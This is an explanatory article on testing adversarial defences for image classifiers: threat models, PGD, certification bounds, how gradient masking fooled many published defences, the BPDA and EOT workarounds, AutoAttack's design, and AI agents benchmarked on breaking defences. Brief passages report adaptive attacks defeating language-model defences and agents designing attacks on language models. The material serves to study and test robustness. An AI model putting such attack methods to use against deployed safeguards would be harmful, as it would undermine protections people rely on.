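# AutoAttack, GMSA and the testing of adversarial defences

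## What robust accuracy measures, and what AutoAttack and GMSA are for

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The best classifiers are neural networks, and someone who knows such a network can make it mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the colour values by amounts too small to notice. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers have studied the effect since about 2013 and have proposed many defences. They usually judge a defence by attacking it and measuring the share of test pictures the classifier still labels correctly. That share is the defence's measured *robust accuracy*.

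AutoAttack (2020) and GMSA, the Greedy Model Space Attack (2021), are tools for measuring robust accuracy. AutoAttack is for classifiers that stay fixed after training, while GMSA is for those that keep learning from the pictures they have to classify. The standard test dataset for both is CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing.

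### The threat model

Testing a defence requires a limit on what counts as "slightly altered". The *threat model* is the description of what the attacker may do, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The goal is usually any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack), sometimes one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

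The attacker's capability is set by the *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the most that any value in the picture may change. On CIFAR-10 it is normally 8/255. Each picture has 3,072 values, a red, a green and a blue one for every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each of them by up to 8 steps in either direction. In symbols, the attacker adds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any single value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These budgets are conventions, small enough that the true label should stay the same. The test would be meaningless without a cap, because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to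 Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may move each value by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within a budget of this kind, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a classifier which fails against tiny, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. Withstanding those changes does not show that a classifier would withstand a realistic attacker.

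Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the network's architecture, its parameters and the details of the defence. A *black-box* attacker lacks this information and may only be able to submit pictures and see the answers. Evaluations normally assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that the opponent knows the design. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each picture.

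Robustness tests assume an opponent instead of trying random changes because random testing is very unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

### How an attack searches

A network's *loss* L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as its answer on picture x gets worse, given the true label y and the network's parameters θ. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to nudge each of the picture's 3,072 values to raise the loss.

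The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in that direction and stops. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many smaller ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by α. The projection Π then brings the result back inside the budget. For an ε of 8/255, it does this by clipping. A value more than 8 away from its original is moved back to a distance of 8, and a value outside the range 0 to 255 is moved to the nearest end of that range. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget and, when training on CIFAR-10, take 7 steps of size 2. Four such steps can move a value from its original to the limit, and the other three allow for a change of direction.

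The same paper turned the attack into a defence, *adversarial training*. The training program runs PGD on each batch of training pictures and then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures instead of the originals. Formally this is a nested problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. By 2020, attacks had broken most other defences. Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

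Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with normally trained ones of the same architecture, still found a loss of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

### Why an attack can only give an upper bound

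Write f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. For n test pictures xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, robust accuracy is

R = (1/n) × the number of pictures i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for **every** δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker may leave a picture unchanged, so any picture the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. R therefore can never exceed clean accuracy.

An attack cannot check every permitted version of a picture. Even in whole colour steps, a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 of them, and an attack tries only a few hundred or a few thousand. If it finds one that the model mislabels, the picture is not robust. If it finds none, the attack may have missed an adversarial example, but the evaluator still scores the picture as robust. Such mistakes can only raise the figure, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on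 R. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including those that nobody has thought of.

A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues measured their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The FGSM figure is therefore at least ten points too high, and a stronger attack might lower the accuracy below 45.8%.

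We usually can't tell how many adversarial examples an attack misses, but for small networks this can be calculated exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses the network and the budget as exact constraints and gives them to a solver, which returns either an adversarial example or a proof that there is none. On one small classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), with a budget of 0.4 on a grey scale from 0 to 1, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 60.8%, while the true figure was 51.0%. At a budget of 0.1, on a network of the same design, the gap was only 0.27 points. These results come from small networks and a single attack, so the ten-point gap does not carry over to CIFAR-10, but it shows that a competent attack can miss many adversarial examples.

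Exact answers are infeasible to compute for large networks. Most of these networks use units called ReLUs, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. A naive solver must consider both states of every unit, which gives up to 2ⁿ cases for n units.

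Tjeng and colleagues got further than this suggests because most units provably cannot change state within a small budget, but that depends heavily on how the network was trained. Two of their digit classifiers each had 4,804 ReLUs. The solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture on the one trained for provability and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one. On the latter, it hit its 20-minute limit on enough pictures to leave the true error rate anywhere between 4.21% and 7.21%.

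### Lower bounds from certification

*Certification* approaches R from the other side. A certification method tries to prove, picture by picture, that no allowed change alters the correct label. The share of pictures with a proof is a lower bound on R, since a picture without one may still be robust. Together the two methods bracket the truth:

certified accuracy ≤ R ≤ accuracy under attack

The lower bound on robust accuracy from a verifier can be close to the upper bound from an attack. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network and tested it at a perturbation size of 8/255. A verifier certified 35.84% of the images, and AutoAttack failed on 36.69%, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between two figures less than one percentage point apart.

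That network gets only 53.69% of clean pictures right, though, whereas the adversarially trained network that served as its teacher gets 73.55% right. The teacher keeps 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds. The 41.99% is therefore an upper bound on the teacher's robust accuracy, and the verifier provides practically no lower bound. Most strong defences are in this position, so estimates of their robustness depend heavily on the quality of the attack.

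*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that one counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate, but a single adversarial example can't refute a robust-accuracy figure. A claim of 60% robust accuracy, for example, already concedes that the classifier fails on 40% of the pictures, so refuting it takes an attack that succeeds on more than 40%.

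### Sampling error

So far R refers to a particular set of test pictures. As an estimate for other pictures of the same kind it has an ordinary sampling error. If a share p of n randomly chosen pictures survives, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and about 1.96 times that, in either direction, gives a 95% interval.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GMSA, used 1,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures for one set of tests to save computation. One fixed model in that set scored 58.0%, with a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000), or 1.6 points, so the score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. For a model that scores 70% on all 10,000 test pictures, the standard error is 0.46 points and the uncertainty is about 0.9 points either way.

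This error is unrelated to the strength of the attack. Using more pictures reduces it, but testing with a weak attack still overestimates robust accuracy, even on a million pictures.

Comparisons can be more precise than these margins suggest if both attacks (or both models) are tested on the same pictures. Anything that makes the sample unusually easy or hard then affects both scores, and only the pictures on which the two results differ contribute to the difference. Suppose one attack leaves 580 of 1,000 pictures correctly classified, another leaves 560, and they disagree on 30 pictures. The 2-point difference then has a standard error of about 0.5 points. With two separate samples, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the difference would be indistinguishable from noise.

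### Static, test-time and transductive defences

Everything above assumes that the attacker can examine the model that will classify the test inputs. This is true for a *static defence*, such as an adversarially trained network, whose parameters and computation are fixed before those inputs arrive. A white-box attacker therefore computes gradients on exactly the model that will later classify the image.

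A *test-time defence* alters the input or the model while classifying. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describes two approaches. In input purification, an extra procedure, often using a second neural network, is meant to clean the picture before it reaches a fixed classifier. In model adaptation, the defence adjusts the classifier's parameters or internal signals to suit the input. Either way, the attacker's gradient has to pass through the defence's extra computation, which may lack a usable gradient, behave randomly or run very slowly. One of the nine defences in that study took 518 times as long per picture as the plain classifier.

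A *transductive defence* is a test-time defence that learns a new model from the batch of unlabelled test inputs. Chen and colleagues describe the contest as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. The defender may train a base model in advance.
2. The attacker takes a batch of clean test pictures, perturbs each one within the budget and passes the batch on without its labels.
3. The defender runs a learning procedure on the perturbed batch and obtains a new model.
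4. A referee scores the new model on that same batch.

The attacker knows the whole learning procedure, apart from any random numbers that the defender draws after step 2. But the final model does not exist yet when the attacker has to commit to the pictures, and any change to the pictures changes the model that will classify them.

DENT, one of the defences in that paper, adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions on incoming images more confident. Another, RMC, adapts the model to one image at a time and carries the adapted model over to the next. Chen and colleagues count both as transductive. They exclude purifiers because the classifier behind a purifier never changes.

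### What each attack is for

AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. It counts a picture as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein built it because evaluators kept choosing weak attacks or poor settings and reporting inflated figures. They asked that it become "the minimal test for any new defense", and did not present it as the ultimate attack. It suits static defences, but Croce and colleagues state that it is not designed for adaptive test-time defences.

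GMSA, published at the ICLR conference in 2022, is for testing transductive defences. The attacker runs the defender's learning procedure repeatedly and looks for perturbed pictures that fool all the models it has produced, hoping they will also fool the next model the defender produces. Chen and colleagues offer GMSA as a baseline for evaluating such defences.

The claim that GMSA is stronger than AutoAttack comes from experiments on transductive defences and applies only to them. The paper that makes this claim used AutoAttack for static models, as the state of the art for that setting. On a static model, every simulated run of the defence returns the same network, so GMSA reduces to an ordinary PGD attack.

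## How defences that passed their own tests were broken

People who propose a defence almost always attack it themselves before they publish, and most of the defences that were later broken had passed that test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They add that breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so papers on the subject tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once and look for what went wrong in the original tests. A few mistakes account for most of the failures, and researchers kept making them after others had described them in print.

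### Attacks that ignored the defence

Some early defences were *detectors*, which flagged suspicious pictures so that the system could refuse them instead of trying to label them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject, assuming different amounts of knowledge on the attacker's part. The weakest attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A stronger attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but cannot inspect it, so they train a copy, attack the copy and try the resulting pictures on the real system. The strongest attacker knows the detector's parameters and designs the attack around them.

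Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. Some designers had tested with FGSM, a single-step attack, or another weak method, while Carlini and Wagner used an attack that searches in many steps for the smallest change that fools the model. All ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

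One of the ten came from Grosse and colleagues, who gave a classifier of handwritten digits an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial", and trained it to give that answer on attacked pictures. The retrained network flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time. The average distance between the original and the altered picture (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

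Gong and colleagues had kept the detector as a separate network, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner joined them into a single imaginary classifier with one extra label. The ordinary labels keep the scores Z_F(x) that the real classifier gives them, and the extra label, "adversarial", gets the score

(Z_D(x) + 1) × the largest of the scores Z_F(x)

Z_D(x) is the detector's score, which is above zero for the pictures it flags. The combined network gives those pictures the extra label and gives the rest an ordinary label. Any picture that gets a wrong ordinary label therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The attack again succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31.

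The choice of loss function in this formula largely decided the outcome. The attack uses a single constant to balance two aims, a small change and a wrong label. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no constant works well and the attack finds few adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner report that the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look far more robust than it is. An evaluator who knows everything about a defence can therefore still overestimate its robustness by choosing the wrong loss.

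Grosse and Gong had made claims only for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner tried both methods on CIFAR-10, where detecting 70% of the adversarial examples meant also flagging 40% of the unmodified images. They advised against relying on MNIST alone.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the attack stalls and the measured robust accuracy rises, even though adversarial examples still exist and a different search could find them. This is called *gradient masking*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term *obfuscated gradients* for cases in which the design of the defence makes masking inevitable.

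Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, under the threat models that the defences' authors had chosen. Since the nine were not picked out as suspicious cases, seven out of nine is a fair indication of how bad testing was in 2018.

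They found three ways in which gradients fail:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. The usual cause is an operation such as rounding, whose output stays constant and then jumps, but numerical errors can have the same effect.
- *Random gradients* (the paper calls them stochastic) come from defences that draw random numbers for each picture. A gradient from one run describes a version of the network that the attacker may never meet again.
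- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from long chains of computation, because every stage multiplies the gradient. If each of 100 stages halves it, about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of it is left. If each stage multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The table shows the defences for which the paper allows a before-and-after comparison. The budget is about 8/255 for all but two of them. It is half as large for cascade adversarial training, and for input transformations it limits the overall distance.

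| Defence | Dataset | Masked gradients | Accuracy in the authors' tests | Accuracy under the stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered, some also random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | random | 32.8% | 0% |
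| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 45.8% | 47% |

### BPDA: a stand-in for a step without a gradient

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the picture through the network to get the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the picture, multiplying by the slope of each operation, so a single operation with a slope of zero makes the whole gradient zero. *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA) leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

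Take a defence that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A value of 101 becomes 96, and so do 100 and 102. The slope is therefore zero, and PGD does not move. With BPDA the attacker proceeds like this:

1. Run the picture through the rounding and the classifier, exactly as the defence does. The classifier receives 96.
2. Work back through the classifier to find the slope of the loss at 96. Suppose it is positive, so a higher value would raise the loss.
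3. Treat the rounding as if it had changed nothing, and apply that slope to the original value, 101.
4. Take a step of 2, to 103, and start again.

The value 103 still rounds to 96, but the next step raises it to 105, which rounds to 112. The attacker has changed the value by 4, well inside a budget of 8, but here the rounding has magnified that change into an increase of 16 in the value the classifier receives.

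In symbols, if g is a preprocessing step whose output is close to its input, and f is what follows, then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Athalye and colleagues used this version, in which the stand-in is "no change", against JPEG compression and against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels. Other operations need a different stand-in because their output looks nothing like their input. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of on-off switches. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Here the attackers replaced the switches with gradual ramps on the backward pass. The inventors of thermometer encoding had designed their own attack for it, which left the network with 50% accuracy. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% with half the budget.

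BPDA has to keep the smooth substitute out of the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend, because it was then computing gradients for a different classifier from the one under attack. BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more steps than an attack with true gradients.

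### EOT: averaging over the defender's random choices

*Expectation over Transformation* (EOT) deals with random defences. The attacker does not know which random numbers the defender will draw, but does know how the defender draws them, and so looks for a change that works on average:

1. Draw several sets of random numbers in the same way as the defence.
2. Compute the gradient separately for each.
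3. Average the gradients.
4. Take one step in the average direction, then draw new random numbers for the next step.

Suppose the defence shifts each picture by a random amount, and the attacker wants to know whether to raise or lower one colour value. Five runs give slopes of +4, −3, +2, −1 and +3. The average is +1, so the attacker raises the value. An attacker who relied on a single run would have moved the value the wrong way in two cases out of five. The method rests on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

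∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

where t is the random transformation and E the average over all the transformations the defence might draw.

One ICLR 2018 defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off a random selection of a network's internal units for each picture. The original test took a single step along a single random gradient. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over ten runs at each step and repairing a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Because a lucky draw might still save a picture, they also used a stricter score that counted a picture as broken only if the network got it wrong in all ten runs, and accuracy was still below 10%.

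Random resizing and padding is a more instructive case because the original paper considered this kind of attack. It tested an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns together, and the defence kept 32.8% accuracy. It dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible", but EOT proved feasible and reduced accuracy to zero. The earlier attack was weaker because it had fitted its changes too closely to the few patterns in its set.

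EOT and BPDA are easy to combine. Two of the input transformations rebuild the picture from random parts and lack a usable gradient, so the attackers used EOT to handle the randomness and BPDA to handle the missing gradient.

### Long chains of computation

PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to replace each incoming picture with a more probable one close by. The search takes many stages, and PixelDefend argues that an attack on the whole system is infeasible because the gradients would vanish and the attack would require too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by skipping these stages on the backward pass.

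Defense-GAN works in a similar way on handwritten digits, replacing the input with the nearest picture that its generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave any picture that the generator can produce unchanged. Athalye and colleagues first searched only among those pictures and found adversarial examples, so even a perfect version would fail. In practice, Defense-GAN finds the nearest picture only approximately, and its errors spoiled many of these examples. A second attack, with BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the pictures. This is the defence that they count as partly broken.

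### Attacks that gave up too early

Uesato and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis in the same year, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), using an attack that does not need the network's gradients. It compares the loss at pairs of nearby pictures and uses the differences to estimate how to change the picture. The attack cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. They argued that a designer who keeps adjusting a model until the available attack fails may make adversarial examples harder for that attack to find without making them rarer.

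The second row of the table fits this description. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training, using its own attack to generate the training pictures. The network kept 80% accuracy against that attack but only 30% against BPDA, much less than adversarial training achieves without thermometer encoding.

There was a clue in their own results. Adversarial examples copied from another network had brought accuracy down to 67%, while a direct attack with full knowledge of the defence left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the direct attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms of the same kind:

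- A single-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- Random guessing inside the budget turns up adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly helps the attacker.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

These symptoms reliably indicate a bad test. It is less certain that a test without them is good, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking.

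### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Much of it is ordinary good practice: state the threat model precisely, report accuracy on unaltered pictures as well, and publish the code and the trained model. The rest concerns the attacks. Evaluators should:

- design at least one adaptive attack, meaning an attack built with knowledge of how this particular defence works;
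- add attacks of other kinds, including one that uses no gradients and one that transfers pictures from another model;
- use BPDA where a step has no usable gradient, and average over the randomness of a random defence;
- keep running the attack until further steps stop lowering the accuracy;
- plot accuracy against the perturbation budget and check that it falls to zero.

Athalye and colleagues had already recommended scoring each picture against whichever attack works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 pictures. Reported separately, each gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but if they succeed on entirely different pictures, the true figure is at most 40%.

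A checklist cannot make people run strong attacks. AutoAttack came out a year later, and the paper that introduced it tested more than 50 published models. Nearly all of them were less accurate under AutoAttack than had been reported.

### Adaptive attacks that did not fit

By 2020 most authors knew they were supposed to try an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, all from papers that had already attempted one. An effective adaptive attack has to target the part the defence relies on, with a loss function that the search can optimise, and Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have broken all thirteen. They also thought that an attacker learns more from a defence's code than from the paper's description, which is often imperfect.

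The pattern continued with newer kinds of defence. In 2022, Croce and colleagues examined nine test-time defences and found that the published figures were too high for all of them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature, describes a similar collapse for purifiers built on diffusion models.

Defences for language models have also been broken. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 of them, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

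### Bugs, and evidence that looked convincing

Even a well-known mistake can get past reviewers. In 2024, Diallo and Patras presented Sabre, a defence that filters the picture and then reconstructs it, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences on computer security. Carlini (2024) re-evaluated it in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses: Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre* and found that a bug in the evaluation code had masked the gradients. Correcting that line reduced accuracy under attack to zero. The masking was unintentional, and readers could not have found its cause from the paper alone, although the results did show the usual symptoms of masked gradients.

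Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) had stronger evidence behind it. The defence gives a network the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It withstood strong standard attacks, and attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers regard as a sign of real robustness. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues traced much of the apparent robustness to gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and the way it combines predictions. They then removed most of that robustness with standard adaptive techniques, including EOT, which had been available for seven years.

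### AI systems that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful fitting to its target. AutoAdvExBench tests how far AI agents can do this work. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. An agent that returned the pictures unchanged would leave the average accuracy at 85.8%.

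To find defences to attack, Carlini and colleagues narrowed some 612,000 papers down to 211 that clearly proposed distinct defences and came with public code. They got the code to run for only 46. The rest failed mostly because the code relied on outdated software or lacked documentation. Outsiders can hardly check the claims in those papers, though the claims may still be right. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from the 46 papers and 24 defences from a self-study course that had been rewritten to make them easy to analyse.

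General-purpose coding agents broke none of the real defences. The benchmark's authors then built an agent that works in four steps, much as a human attacker would. Of the language models they tried in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the 51 real implementations:

| Step | Implementations that passed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and get its prediction | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
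| Make a single-step attack (FGSM) work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack (PGD) work | 11 |

Twenty of the 51 attempts thus failed before the agent had a working copy of the defence to attack. The later difficulties are familiar from 2018. In one case, an operation had no gradient, so the agent made one up using the sum of the picture's pixels, which gives no useful direction. Where a gradient existed but was masked, the agent never found the right remedy. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have.

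Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 real implementations. Both counts need some caution, because some defences may have run with poor settings or in simplified form, and the benchmark paper does not treat a success as conclusive evidence against the original defence.

The scores rose quickly. The later conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (July 2025), reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. The best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. The benchmark's public log of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models have all since been superseded, so the scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Some evidence for this comes from *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents designed attacks on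 language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

If agents do become good at this, researchers who propose a defence will have less excuse for skipping the adaptive attack. They could have an agent try to break the defence before a reviewer does, for a few dollars (the 2025 runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 each). An agent's failure to break it would still prove little, for the same reason that a human attacker's failure proves little.

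### The defences that kept their claims

Some defences have withstood later attacks, chiefly adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and reduced its accuracy to 47%, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. They found no sign of masked gradients, and noted that Mądry and colleagues had run all the checks for masking. The claim made for cascade adversarial training, a variant that uses adversarial examples from an earlier model, also held up.

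Both defences were originally tested with a strong attack and, as a result, made modest claims. Cascade adversarial training claimed only 16% at a budget at which ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%, so it was not a good defence even though its claim held up in a re-test. Additions meant to improve on adversarial training fared badly. For example, adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

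The counts of broken defences also make the field look worse than it is. AutoAdvExBench includes only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would very likely work on the others. That makes sense for a benchmark of attacks, but it leaves out many of the defences most likely to hold. The share of defences that an attacker breaks in the benchmark is therefore not an estimate of the share of all published defences that are worthless.

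Athalye and colleagues point out that adversarial training against changes measured in one way, such as by the largest change to any colour value, gives only limited protection against changes measured in another. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against accuracy on altered ones, usually stands up well. Croce and colleagues measured one TRADES network at 53.9%, close to the 53.7% in an earlier paper. But Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight between the two aims make TRADES mask its gradients, so that a gradient-based attack overestimates its robustness.

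## How AutoAttack works and what it found

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 checklist could end up with poor evaluations. AutoAttack therefore leaves the evaluator nothing to adjust. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD-CE, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, runs once for 100 steps on the usual loss function.
2. APGD-T runs the same search with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong labels in turn for 100 steps each.
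3. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine target labels and 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of the picture.

Each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the previous ones, and one success is enough to count a picture as broken. A picture that survives every attack has been through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries.

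### APGD: choosing the step size automatically

The step size in PGD can greatly affect how robust a model appears. When Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 model, it kept 17.0% accuracy with steps of a tenth of the perturbation budget, but only 4.4% with steps of twice the budget. On another model the longer steps made the attack weaker, leaving 9.7% accuracy instead of 1.9%.

Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with long steps and shortens them when the search stops making progress. At each step it first makes an ordinary PGD move to a provisional point z. It then goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move:

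z = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL) )

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

The step size η starts at 2ε. If the budget ε is 8 colour steps, η is 16, enough to move any value from one limit to the other. Suppose the first step raised a colour value by 8, and the gradient now points down. The provisional point is 8 below the original, which is 16 below the current value. The attack combines three quarters of that move, 12 down, with a quarter of the previous move, 2 up, so the value ends 2 below its original. This carry-over from the previous move, called *momentum*, steadies the search while the steps are still very long.

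In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

The condition on the highest loss detects a search that keeps passing the 75% test without making progress. Such a search may raise the loss a little on most steps, then lose all of that gain on the next. After every halving, APGD returns to the best point it has found and continues from there.

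The checkpoints are closer together towards the end, so the search explores widely at first and then refines what it has found. They also scale with the length of the run, so a run of 40 steps differs from the first 40 steps of a run of 100 because it starts refining earlier. In Croce and Hein's experiments, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached higher final values.

The AutoAttack paper compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and the same number of steps for every attack. On the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving 54.00% accuracy and the most successful single version of PGD leaving 54.84%. APGD therefore mainly helps people who would otherwise have picked a bad step size. It lost mostly on models with masked gradients, where very large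 fixed steps act as a kind of random search.

### The DLR loss

A network gives each label a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual loss is *cross-entropy* (the CE in APGD-CE), which is −log p_y for the true label y. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong labels i

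When the network is nearly certain of the right answer, all these weights are close to zero. If three labels have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The weights are then −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, which give the attack a direction to follow.

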